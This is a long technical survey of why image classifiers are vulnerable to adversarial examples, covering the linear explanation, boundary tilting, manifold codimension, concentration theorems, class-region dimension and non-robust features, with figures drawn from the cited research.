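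In the paper's famous illustration, the method changes the label GoogLeNet, a predecessor of Inception v3, gives a picture from "panda" to "gibbon". The attack was untargeted, meaning it aimed for any wrong label rather than "gibbon" specifically. The budget was 0.007 on the network's input scale, which matches the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store and is half the budget of the guacamole attack.

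On MNIST digits, changing each pixel by up to 0.25 made a linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of the images. A deeper "maxout" network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but people can still read the digits because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. On CIFAR-10 photographs, changes of up to 0.1 per pixel produced an error rate of about 87%.

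Goodfellow and colleagues took an image of a digit and increased ε step by step along a single sign direction. The logits changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. An attacker who finds a good direction therefore doesn't need to get the distance exactly right, as they would if adversarial examples were isolated points. These results count against an earlier suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples might be scattered through image space like the rational numbers among the real numbers, so rare that a random test never finds one but so dense that one lies near every picture.

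The linear view also predicts that different models will make the same mistakes, because they learn similar weights from the same data. When the maxout network and a linear classifier both mislabelled an altered digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. In the same comparison, the maxout network agreed only 54.3% of the time with a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern. The radial basis function network also mislabelled many altered digits, but its average confidence in those wrong labels was only 1.2%.

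### Where the linear argument falls short

If the loss were linear throughout the budget, a single sign step would find the best perturbation. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests on Inception v3, the single step did nearly as much damage at 2/255 as the basic iterative attack, so at this budget, the one used for the guacamole example, relying on the linear approximation works almost as well for an attacker. The approximation breaks down at larger budgets. A linear score would move eight times as far at 16/255, yet the single step did no more damage there than at 2/255, while the iterative least-likely-class attack fooled the network on almost every image file. Defenders ran into the same problem when networks trained to withstand the fast gradient sign method soon fell to attacks with several steps, as Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) recount in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*

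Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, dispute the argument even for linear classifiers. The change in score, w·η, grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score itself if the weights stay as well aligned with the picture. In the example with equal weights, the attack changes the score by 2,104m, compared with 4.1m for random noise. But if half the weights are positive, a picture that matched them perfectly would score about 134,000m, and the attack would change that by less than 2%. The comparison with random noise therefore shows which direction to push in, but not that the boundary is close.

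To test whether more pixels make a classifier easier to fool, researchers enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51, and trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of test digits took a change with an L2 size of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel in either case, so the extra dimensions did not make the classifier easier to fool.

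They also built a high-dimensional problem with no adversarial examples. Each picture has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 pictures of each class learned weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. An attacker who follows those weights has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary, and going further produces a genuine picture of the other class. Even with 10,000 inputs and a linear classifier, the attack fails if each pixel can change by much less than half the range from black to white.

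Attacks on linear digit classifiers also don't look much like attacks on ImageNet networks. The perturbation that turns 3s into 7s is clearly visible and resembles the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, whereas GoogLeNet's perturbation is faint, fine-grained and meaningless to the eye. So the linear argument correctly describes how small pixel changes add up, but a faint perturbation can fool a classifier only if its weights are also badly placed.

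### A tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin trace the boundary's bad placement to directions in which the pictures hardly vary. In a two-pixel picture, for example, the first pixel might be dark (0.2) in one class and light (0.8) in the other, while the second is always 0.5. An upright classifier's score is the first pixel minus 0.5, ignoring the second pixel. A tilted classifier adds 30 times the second pixel minus 0.5, or 30 × (second pixel − 0.5), to that score. Both return "light" when the score is above zero.

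| Picture | Pixel values | Upright score | Tilted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Dark | 0.20, 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Light, slightly altered | 0.80, 0.48 | 0.30 | −0.30 |

The two classifiers give the same answer on every real picture, because the second pixel is always 0.5 and the extra term is then zero. On a graph with the first pixel on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, the real pictures lie on a horizontal line. Both boundaries cross that line at the same point, the upright one at a right angle and the tilted one at such a shallow angle that it passes only 0.01 below the light picture and 0.01 above the dark one. Starting from the light picture, an attacker has to darken the first pixel by 0.3 to cross the upright boundary, but can cross the tilted one by lowering the second pixel by a little over 0.01.

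Real pictures vary at least slightly in most directions, so tilting the boundary changes the labels the classifier gives some of them, but that share can be tiny. Tanay and Griffin calculate it for data in a bell-shaped cloud with a variance of 1 in one direction and a millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the label of only 0.2% of the data. If the centers of the two classes differ only in the high-variance direction, the same tilt reduces their distance from the boundary to about a sixth of what it was.

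This account allows an accurate classifier to be fragile but doesn't explain why training would produce one. For linear classifiers, Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. When the penalty on large weights is weak, training fits a few awkward pictures using directions in which the data vary little, and this tilts the boundary. A stronger penalty reduces the tilt. The remedy doesn't transfer easily to deep networks, since Goodfellow and colleagues found that generic measures against overfitting did not make theirs much less vulnerable. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the tilt explanation to deep networks, with the conjecture that training on adversarial examples removes the tilt.

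### Directions the training data never constrained

Photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow. A cat can turn its head or sit in different light, but neighbouring pixels mostly change together, and almost none of the possible settings of an image's 268,203 values look like a photograph. Many researchers therefore picture the images of a class as a manifold, the general term for curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional equivalents. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) focuses on the manifold's codimension, the number of dimensions of the whole space minus the number of dimensions of the manifold. A thread in a room has one dimension in a space of three, so its codimension is two.

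A classifier can label every point on the manifold correctly and still be wrong just off it. To resist an attacker who can change a picture by up to ε, it has to be right everywhere within ε of the manifold, a region with as many dimensions as the whole space. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that training pictures cover very little of this region. Suppose the data fill a flat two-dimensional sheet in a space of d dimensions, and the training points form a grid dense enough that every point on the sheet is within ε of one of them. Their formula then implies that the regions within ε of a training point cover at most π/d of the space within ε of the sheet. That is 3.1% in 100 dimensions and 0.6% in 500, even though the same regions cover the whole sheet.

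Nothing in ordinary training corrects how a classifier responds to variations missing from its training pictures. For example, if an input is zero in every training picture, the slope of the loss with respect to any first-layer weight attached to that input is also zero, so gradient descent never moves the weight from its random starting value. When an attacker changes that input, those random weights affect the classifier's output.

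To test the effect of unused dimensions, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell placed two circles, with radii of 1 and 3, in spaces with more and more of them. They trained networks on 1,000 points from each circle. The networks became steadily easier to fool as dimensions were added, even though the circles stayed equally far apart. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, classified the same adversarial examples almost perfectly. Moving a point into an unused dimension takes it farther from every training point without changing which one is closest.

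With 500 unused dimensions, 93% of the adversarial perturbations were within 10 degrees of a right angle to the circle. This is weak evidence by itself, because nearly every random direction in such a space is also almost at a right angle to the circle. The drop in robustness is more convincing, though circles are much simpler than photographs.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) examines adversarial examples both on and off the manifold. One of its data sets consisted of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by known amounts, so the researchers knew exactly which images lay on the manifold. When they took ordinary PGD adversarial examples and searched for the nearest image on the manifold, they almost always got the original image back, which showed that the attack had moved it in a direction nearly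 perpendicular to the manifold.

Stutz and colleagues then restricted the attack to the manifold by changing the settings that generate a picture rather than changing its pixels directly. This attack was considerably harder, but it still caused mistakes. It rotated or shifted the letters. For handwritten characters and clothing, they had to approximate the manifold with a trained image generator. On these images, the attack made changes such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. The networks mislabelled pictures that a person would still read correctly.

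As Stutz and colleagues increased the training set from 250 pictures to 40,000, the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell roughly in line with the ordinary error rate. Attacks that could leave the manifold worked about as well as before. On-manifold adversarial examples therefore behave like ordinary mistakes that an attacker has searched for, and codimension doesn't explain them. The guacamole cat, with its faint noise, looks much more like an off-manifold example.

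### Two concentric spheres

Adversarial examples don't require many unused dimensions. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) made a data set of points in 500 dimensions, with one class on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 around the same center. Each sphere has 499 dimensions, which leaves only one unused. The classifier only needs a point's distance from the center to identify its class.

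"Adversarial Spheres" describes a ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points to tell two concentric spheres apart. The network made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. However, a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) that puts the point back on its own sphere after every step, so the true class never changes, did find errors. On the inner sphere, these errors were at an average L2 distance of only 0.18 from a random starting point, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. The attack found no errors when the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions.

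A theorem explains how errors can be so rare and yet so close. If a classifier gets a share p of the inner sphere right, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean of a bell curve that leaves a share p below it. The errors are farthest away, on average, when they all sit together in a cap around one pole. On an ordinary three-dimensional sphere, a cap covering 1% of the surface extends about 11 degrees from the pole. In 500 dimensions, a 1% cap reaches to within about 6 degrees of the equator. Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so the cap is close to nearly everything.

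With an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the formula gives an average distance of at most 0.10. Doubling this would require an error rate of about 1 in 600,000. An error rate of 1 in 10 million allows about 0.23, so the network's 0.18 was not far below the limit. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 more networks of three designs, and whenever they could measure the error rate, the average distance was close to the limit. On this data set, the average distance can increase much further only if the error rate falls sharply.

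The researchers also studied a simpler network whose boundary is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere described by 500 coefficients. The network classifies every point correctly only if every coefficient is between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random ones, yet well over half of its coefficients were outside that range. The effects of the coefficients that were too high and too low canceled out on random points, but an attacker could pick a point where they didn't. When the researchers started one network from a perfect solution, further training lowered its average loss but raised its worst-case loss, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

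Gilmer and colleagues found that the limit doesn't carry over to MNIST's images of handwritten digits. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had an average distance of 1.3 to the nearest error, but they could construct a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits at an average distance of 6.59. The network's errors were therefore about five times closer than its error rate required. Such a distant set is possible because digits, unlike points on a sphere, vary a lot in a few directions and little in the others, so errors can lie far out along a high-variance direction.

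### Is some vulnerability unavoidable?

Other theorems drop the link to error rates and cover every possible classifier, including a perfect one. Shafahi and colleagues consider the cube of all images with pixel values from 0 to 1. Suppose the images of one class are nowhere more than U times as dense as they would be if they were spread evenly over the cube, and the classifier assigns that class to no more than half of the cube. Then the probability that a random image of the class is already misclassified, or is within L2 distance ε of an image with another label, is at least

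1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

The reason is similar to the one for the sphere. In many dimensions, any region that fills half the cube is within a short distance of nearly every point in the other half. The guacamole attack had a maximum L2 distance of about 4.1, and at that distance the subtracted term is roughly U × 10⁻²⁴. If a class were spread evenly over the cube, U would be 1 and practically every image would be vulnerable.

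The guarantee then depends on U, which can be enormous. Suppose a class is spread evenly over images whose pixel values all fall below the top 0.025% of the range. The class still seems to fill the cube, but across 268,203 values this restriction raises U to about 10²⁹, and the theorem no longer guarantees anything, though the class may still be vulnerable. Real photographs are far more concentrated than this, so the formula can't explain the guacamole cat.

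The theorem is also weak for the per-pixel budgets that most attacks use. For example, a classifier might label images only by whether the first pixel is above 0.5. With an L2 budget of 4.1, an attacker can change that pixel to any value and flip any image's label. With a per-pixel budget of 2/255, the attacker can flip the label only if the first pixel is within 0.0078 of the threshold, which is true for less than 2% of the cube.

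Shafahi and colleagues doubt that the number of pixels itself makes classifiers vulnerable. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness stays the same relative to the size of the image. Ordinary networks were still easier to fool on the enlarged digits, and the researchers attribute this to the training process. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 values and also come in ten classes. The photographs were much easier to attack, even when the networks had been trained to resist attacks, so the researchers suspect that the complexity of the images matters more than their size.

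Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoid the problem of concentrated classes by starting from an image generator, a program that turns a list of d random numbers into a picture. They assume that it is smooth, so that moving the random numbers by a distance t moves the picture by at most L × t. If no class makes up more than half of the pictures, the share that a perturbation of size η can push into another class is at least

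1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)² / 2)

Setting η to 2L gives at least 83%. A typical picture, scaled to match its random numbers, has an L2 length of about √d. If L is 1, a perturbation of length 2 is 20% of the picture's length when d is 100, and 2% when d is 10,000. So if pictures come from a smooth generator with many random inputs, small adversarial perturbations must exist for any classifier.

They checked the theorem against networks on two data sets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. For each data set, they used a generator with 100 random inputs. The table gives the perturbation size at which a quarter of the pictures change label, as a percentage of a typical picture's length.

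| Data and network | Theorem's upper limit | Measured, result must be a generated picture | Measured, any perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, LeNet | 36% | 3.3% | 0.39% |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 36% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 10% | 0.59% | 0.02% |

A perturbation one five-hundredth the size of the theorem's upper limit was enough to fool the CIFAR-10 network. Fawzi and colleagues think their estimate of the generator's smoothness makes the limit too high, so the true gap may be smaller. Even so, the theorem doesn't explain most of the networks' weakness. The last two columns fit the codimension argument better. On CIFAR-10, attacks restricted to generated pictures needed perturbations about 30 times larger than unrestricted attacks did. For the stronger network on SVHN, the difference was only twofold.

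Both theorems apply to any rule for labelling pictures, including a person's judgement. If natural images met the assumptions with a limit as small as 2/255 per pixel, people would mislabel most photographs after some change within that limit. As far as anyone can tell, they don't. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision resists small perturbations, a smooth generator with very many random inputs can't be a correct model of natural images. The evidence about people isn't conclusive, because nobody can compute an input gradient for a human brain and run PGD on it. But the large distances that Yang and colleagues measured between photographs of different classes also suggest that a robust rule is possible.

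Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the assumptions on real images by shrinking high-resolution pictures to several smaller sizes, which changes the number of pixels but keeps the content. As resolution rose, each class occupied an exponentially shrinking share of image space, the opposite of what the theorems about evenly spread classes require. Robust classifiers may therefore exist for such images. Yet every type of network they tested was easier to fool at higher resolutions, and they leave open whether this is due to how the data is arranged or how the networks are designed.

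They also found that a targeted attack needed only a slightly larger perturbation than an untargeted one, and that the difference shrank as resolution rose. For an image as large as the one Inception v3 takes, forcing a particular wrong label, such as guacamole, should require little more perturbation than forcing any wrong label.

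## How much of image space each class occupies

Salvatore and colleagues measure the region of image space that a trained network assigns to each class, whereas the theorems about spheres and cubes start from assumptions about where images lie. They find that this region extends in nearly every direction, while photographs of the same class vary in only ten or twenty. They propose that these extra directions cause adversarial examples. If the region a network labels "guacamole" reaches almost everywhere, part of it lies close to any photograph of a cat.

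They call the region a perceptual manifold. For a class c, it is the set of all images x, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, for which

p(c | x) > p₀

where p(c | x) is the probability the network gives class c, and p₀ is a confidence threshold of 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and 0.8 for ImageNet. The definition covers every possible image, so a network's guacamole manifold includes any television static that the network confidently labels guacamole. The codimension argument, by contrast, concerns the photographs themselves. Nobody can change how many dimensions photographs of cats have, but a different way of training might shrink the region a network labels "cat".

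### Sampling a region and counting its dimensions

Such a region contains too many images to list, so Salvatore and colleagues sample from it using a method similar to PGD. Each sample starts as static, with every pixel value drawn at random between 0 and 1. The program takes a gradient step that raises the log-probability of the chosen class, clips the pixel values to that range, and repeats until the probability passes the threshold. They collected up to a million samples per class, each starting from new static. The method has no perturbation budget, so a sample can end up anywhere in the cube of possible images.

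They then estimate the region's dimension in two ways. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread over different directions. It uses the variances λ₁ to λ_D of the samples along D perpendicular directions, chosen so that the samples' positions along them are uncorrelated:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

For three-pixel images, variances of 1, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 9/3, or 3 dimensions. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18, or 2 dimensions, because most of the variance is in one direction. If only one direction has any variance, the ratio is 1.

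The two-nearest-neighbours method (2NN) estimates dimension by dividing each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. On a flat sheet, the second neighbour is often noticeably farther away, but in many dimensions the two distances are almost equal. In d dimensions, half of the ratios should be below 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for 2 dimensions, 1.035 for 20 and 1.0014 for 500. The method finds the d that best fits all the ratios. The number of samples it needs grows exponentially with d, and with too few samples the estimate is too low. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the estimate was still rising at a million samples, so the large values are lower bounds. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) uses a related estimator, with 20 neighbours by default, because earlier work had found it more reliable on images.

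### Thousands of dimensions against ten or twenty

| Model | Pixel values per image | Network's region, PR | Network's region, 2NN | Photographs, PR | Photographs, 2NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 | about 10 | about 20 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not measured | about 20 | not measured |
| CLIP, small images (cat) | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 | 10 | 21 |
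| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 | about 20 | about 45 |

The first two networks had ordinary training. They classify 94.8% and 76.5% of clean test images correctly, but none under attack. Their samples from every class look like static to a person.

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) also supports the low figures for photographs. It puts the dimension of ImageNet as a whole between 26 and 43, using the estimator based on more neighbours. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022), Fort, Cubuk and colleagues give a higher figure, a participation ratio of 260 for the photographs of a CIFAR-10 class. But they also report that about 98 directions account for 90% of the variance, which limits the participation ratio to about 121, so the 260 must come from a different definition or a mistake.

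Results from CLIP show that the high figures for networks don't depend on training with ImageNet's labels. This OpenAI model was trained on images paired with text and has no fixed list of classes. It turns an image and a piece of text into two lists of numbers and scores the match by the cosine of the angle between them. Salvatore and colleagues defined the region for a text such as "a photo of a bedroom" as all images that score at least 0.6. This threshold is so strict that it excludes typical photographs of bedrooms, since photographs that fit a simple description score only about 0.3. Static scores about 0.25.

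They also tried a prompt of random letters. Its region had about the same dimension as the regions for real descriptions, and its samples also looked like static. Since a meaningless prompt gives the same result, the variety of furniture and lighting in bedrooms can't be why CLIP's bedroom region has so many dimensions.

### Dimension is not volume

No image can have a probability above 0.9 for two classes at once, so the ten CIFAR-10 regions don't overlap, and on average each fills at most a tenth of image space. Salvatore and colleagues write that a region with 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions fills nearly all of image space, but this can't be true if it refers to volume.

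A region can have as many dimensions as the cube of possible images and still fill almost none of its volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of image classes by drawing a tight box around each class's pictures, aligned with the directions in which they vary most. For vegetable seeds photographed at 32 × 32 pixels, their average figure corresponds to a box with about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube's volume. Yet the box has some width in every direction, so it has all 3,072 dimensions.

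Strictly speaking, every perceptual manifold has as many dimensions as image space itself. A network's probabilities change continuously with the pixels, so an image with a cat probability of 95% stays above 90% after a small enough change in any direction. The same is probably true of people, who still see a cat under a little static. The dimension estimates describe how widely a set of samples spreads, and the samples for networks and people come from different procedures. The network's samples are images that an optimiser found. For people, Salvatore and colleagues used existing photographs, which leave out the drawings, cartoons and noisy pictures that a person would also call a cat.

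An attacker's task depends on the distance to a class's region, and a region can be close to every image without taking up much volume. In Gilmer and colleagues' sphere, errors covering 1% of the surface could lie close to nearly every point. The ten regions could likewise be thin and interleaved, with part of each one near every image.

### The ellipsoid model

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues replace the class region with a d-dimensional ellipsoid (a stretched ball) centered at a random point in a D-dimensional cube. They then calculate the distance from a second random point to the ellipsoid.

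The calculation splits the gap into two parts. Along any one direction, the squared difference between two random points of the cube averages 1/6. The ellipsoid has no width in D − d of the directions, so nothing closes the gap there, and those directions contribute (D − d)/6 to the squared distance. In the other d directions, the second point is typically √(d/6) from the center, and the ellipsoid itself covers some of that. Adding the two parts gives

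expected squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii, meaning the square root of their average square.

They drew the radii at random between 6 and 30, which makes R 19.3 and gives a full-dimensional ellipsoid roughly the volume they had estimated for the standard network's region. With D at 3,072, the expected squared distance to a 20-dimensional ellipsoid is about 509, almost the same as the 512 between two random points. The second term stays at zero until d passes about 2,230, where the squared distance is 140. At 3,060 dimensions, the formula gives about 13.

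Salvatore and colleagues report a distance of about 500 for low dimensions, which matches the formula, but about 50 for full dimension, which doesn't. The mismatch arises because the formula's second term treats the ellipsoid as a ball of radius 19.3. The ellipsoid's radius is only about 6 along its short axes, so a random point can lie well outside the surface there, and extra room along the long axes doesn't make up for it. Solving for the nearest point on the ellipsoid itself gives about 52, close to the reported value. The general trend still holds, but the formula is about four times too low at full dimension, where it matters most.

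Even the correct value is too large to explain real attacks. In the model, a typical image is at a squared distance of about 50 from the class region. The usual budget for CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value, allows a squared distance of at most 3.0, yet attacks within it can reduce the standard network's accuracy to zero.

The mismatch is greater on ImageNet. If ResNet-50's regions had 130,000 dimensions, the first term alone would be about 3,400, but the 2/255 budget of the guacamole attack allows only 9.3 on an image of that size. The first term would be within that limit only if no more than about 56 of the 150,528 dimensions were missing. This is possible because 130,000 is a lower bound, but it would mean the measured dimension is much too imprecise to predict how close the region is.

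### Eighteen networks compared

If the hypothesis is right, networks that resist attacks better should have class regions of lower dimension, and those regions should lie farther from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests all entries with the same group of strong attacks. Most of these networks had been trained in some way to resist attacks.

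Both predictions held. As robust accuracy rose, the average participation ratio of the class regions fell from about 3,060 to about 250, and the 2NN estimate fell from at least 500 to about 150. The squared distance from random static to the region rose from near zero to about 600. This distance is an upper bound because the program records the first point it reaches in the region, and a nearer one may exist. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same two trends.

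Sample images from four of the 18 networks give a more detailed picture.

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio of class regions | What the samples look like |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 on average | static |
| 43.2% | from 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | nothing recognizable |
| 60.0% | 289 (horse), 307 (dog) | recognizable horses and dogs |
| 71.1% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog), 140 (horse) | recognizable deer, dogs and horses |

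On the most robust networks, gradient ascent starting from static sometimes produced a recognizable picture of the right animal, but only for the classes with the lowest dimensions. Even these regions don't spread in the same directions as photographs do. The main directions of variation in the two sets overlapped only slightly more than would be expected by chance, even for the most robust networks.

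The second row fits the hypothesis less well. That network still classified 43% of test images correctly under attack, but its frog region's participation ratio was only 56 below the maximum. A network can evidently become much more robust while some of its class regions still spread in nearly every direction.

### What starting from static does to the numbers

Uniform static has the same variance, 1/12, in every direction, so its participation ratio is 3,072 for images of CIFAR-10's size. If a network labels static "cat" after a faint perturbation, each perturbed sample is still almost pure static. A million such samples will therefore have nearly the full dimension of static, unless the perturbations are concentrated in a few directions. This high dimension results from starting with static and from the network's fragility, so we can infer little from it about the rest of the cat region.

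The reported values are almost exactly what pure static would produce. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that the participation ratio comes out too low when it is computed from limited data. With P samples of Q values each, it is roughly

1/PR ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ

where γ is the ratio that unlimited data would give. For pure static the last term vanishes. A million images of static would then score about 3,063 at CIFAR-10's size and about 130,800 at ImageNet's. The figures for the two standard networks are about 3,060 and over 130,000. CLIP's full-size figure is about 3% above the value for static, so the match there is only rough.

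Two other measurements also suggest that the samples resemble static. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, the variances of the samples cluster tightly around 0.1, close to static's 1/12, or 0.083. The samples also have about equal strength in fine and coarse patterns, as static does, whereas coarse patterns dominate photographs. So for ordinary networks, the participation ratio adds very little to the fact that static needed only a small change.

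The same problem affects the comparison of 18 networks. With a fragile network, the samples barely move, so the distance is small and they keep roughly the dimension of static. With a robust network, gradient ascent has to overwrite most of the static before the probability passes the threshold. At a squared distance of 600, a sample has moved farther than the typical distance between two random images and has gained structure that it shares with other samples of its class. This overwriting both increases the distance and lowers the dimension. Robust accuracy also depends on distance, since it measures how often an attack fails to reach a wrong label within a fixed limit on perturbation size. The two successful predictions are therefore closer to a single finding than to two independent ones.

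Some of the drop in dimension may also come from the confidence threshold, which is a stricter test for robust networks. They assign 60–70% confidence to CIFAR-10 photographs they label correctly, while standard networks often assign 95% or more. A threshold of 0.9 therefore includes many ordinary photographs in a standard network's region but excludes most of them from a robust network's. Setting each network's threshold according to its confidence on real photographs would show how much of the drop comes from this difference.

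### Starting from photographs and blank images

Salvatore and colleagues also measured the distance to the region for "truck" from photographs of other classes instead of static. Across the networks, these distances correlated closely with the distances from static and were slightly shorter. This is better evidence for the claim that every image is close to every class than any estimate of dimension, because it measures closeness directly and starts from the kind of image an attacker would use.

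Fort and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2026 paper, had measured class regions by a different method. They started from a training photograph of another class and let an optimiser change it only by combining a small number of random directions, with no limit on the size of the change. They then added directions until the network gave the target class a probability of 50%. If d directions are enough in an image space of D dimensions, the region's effective dimension is D − d. On CIFAR-10, where D is 3,072, fewer than 72 directions were enough for every class with an ordinary network, so each class region has an effective dimension above 3,000.

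So the high dimension isn't only a product of static. But this method shows only that the class region lies in a great many directions from the starting photograph, not how far away it is. That distance matters to an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 2/255.

*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) started from an entirely black image. Its program changes a random color channel of a random pixel to a random value and keeps the change if the probability of the target class goes up, without using gradients. After 50,000 tries per class, ResNet-50 gave the target label a median confidence of 98%, although only 1.25% of the pixels were no longer black. The program succeeded for 96% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on ResNet-50 and for all of them on a vision transformer, a newer type of network. The colored dots are visible, so these aren't small perturbations in the usual sense, but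 the results show that a crude search from a black image, as from static, can reach a region of high confidence for nearly every class.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements around real photographs. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, the researchers searched for the smallest change that altered the label, then the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. In an ordinary network, even the fiftieth change was hard to see. They also tried random combinations of these directions and found that the boundary was usually close there too. An attacker therefore has a large, continuous set of small changes to choose from, much as Mądry and colleagues' many PGD endpoints had suggested.

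Fifty directions are a small fraction of 3,072, and the search accepted any wrong label. Paiton and colleagues also excluded combinations that reached the boundary only at impossible pixel values, in some cases more than half of those tried. Their results support the claim that the boundary is close in many directions, but they don't confirm that every class is close in nearly all of them.

### Whether lower dimension makes a network robust

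Beyond reporting a correlation, Salvatore and colleagues argue that no network can become fully robust until its class regions have about as few dimensions as the human ones. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier shows that this isn't true in general. It classifies 10,000-pixel pictures that are half noise and half solid black or white. The region it labels "white" takes up about half of the cube and extends in all 10,000 dimensions, while genuine white pictures vary in only 5,000. Small perturbations still can't fool the classifier, because the region's boundary is far from the genuine pictures of both classes.

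Fort and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with a simple rule that fewer dimensions are better. In their networks, higher-dimensional class regions went with better accuracy, larger training sets and greater resistance to random noise and other ordinary damage to images. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with randomly shuffled labels, which learned nothing useful about the classes, had lower-dimensional regions than a properly trained network, so a low dimension can come from learning the wrong thing. They tested random damage, not adversarial attacks, so the two papers don't flatly contradict each other.

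None of the networks in the 18-network comparison was trained to have smaller class regions. Dimension fell as a by-product of the methods that made the networks robust, and those methods also changed much else about them. A direct test would train networks to shrink their class regions without showing them adversarial examples, and then attack them. If these networks resisted the attacks, the case that lower dimension causes robustness would be much stronger.

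## What ImageNet training teaches a model to look for

Training on ImageNet lowers the average loss over labelled photographs. Any pattern that predicts the label can help lower it, whether that pattern is a cat's ears and whiskers or something too faint for people to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace many adversarial examples to these faint patterns. Their explanation adds to the geometric accounts, which describe how a decision boundary can pass close to a photograph, by giving a reason why ordinary training would put it there.

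### Any pattern that predicts the label

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry the picture is. Suppose there are two classes, coded as y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is also robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has changed each image, within the budget, to make y · f(x) as low as possible:

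𝔼[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but fails this test.

For example, suppose one feature measures head shape and gives +1 or −1, matching the label on 90% of images. Multiplied by the label, which is also +1 or −1, it averages 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. If an attacker can lower this product by at most 0.2 per image, the average is still at least 0.6 under attack. Another feature measures a faint texture and matches the label on 95% of images, for an average of 0.9, but an attacker can lower its product by 2 per image, which brings the average down to −1.1. Ordinary training computes the loss on unaltered images, so it gives the texture at least as much weight as the head shape.

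### Removing the non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to strip the non-robust features from a training set. Nobody can list a network's features as patterns of pixels, so they used another network as a filter. This network had gone through adversarial training, meaning it learned from adversarial examples generated as it trained. For each CIFAR-10 training photograph, they picked another photograph at random and adjusted its pixels until the filter network computed nearly the same final list of numbers for both. They gave the adjusted picture the label of the photograph it now matched. Patterns that the filter network ignores still come from the randomly picked photograph, so they are unrelated to the label.

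They then trained a new network on the filtered pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test photographs. As a control, they made a second set of pictures using an ordinary network as the filter. The budgets in the table are L2 distances.

| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, budget 0.25 | Accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
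| Original photographs, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
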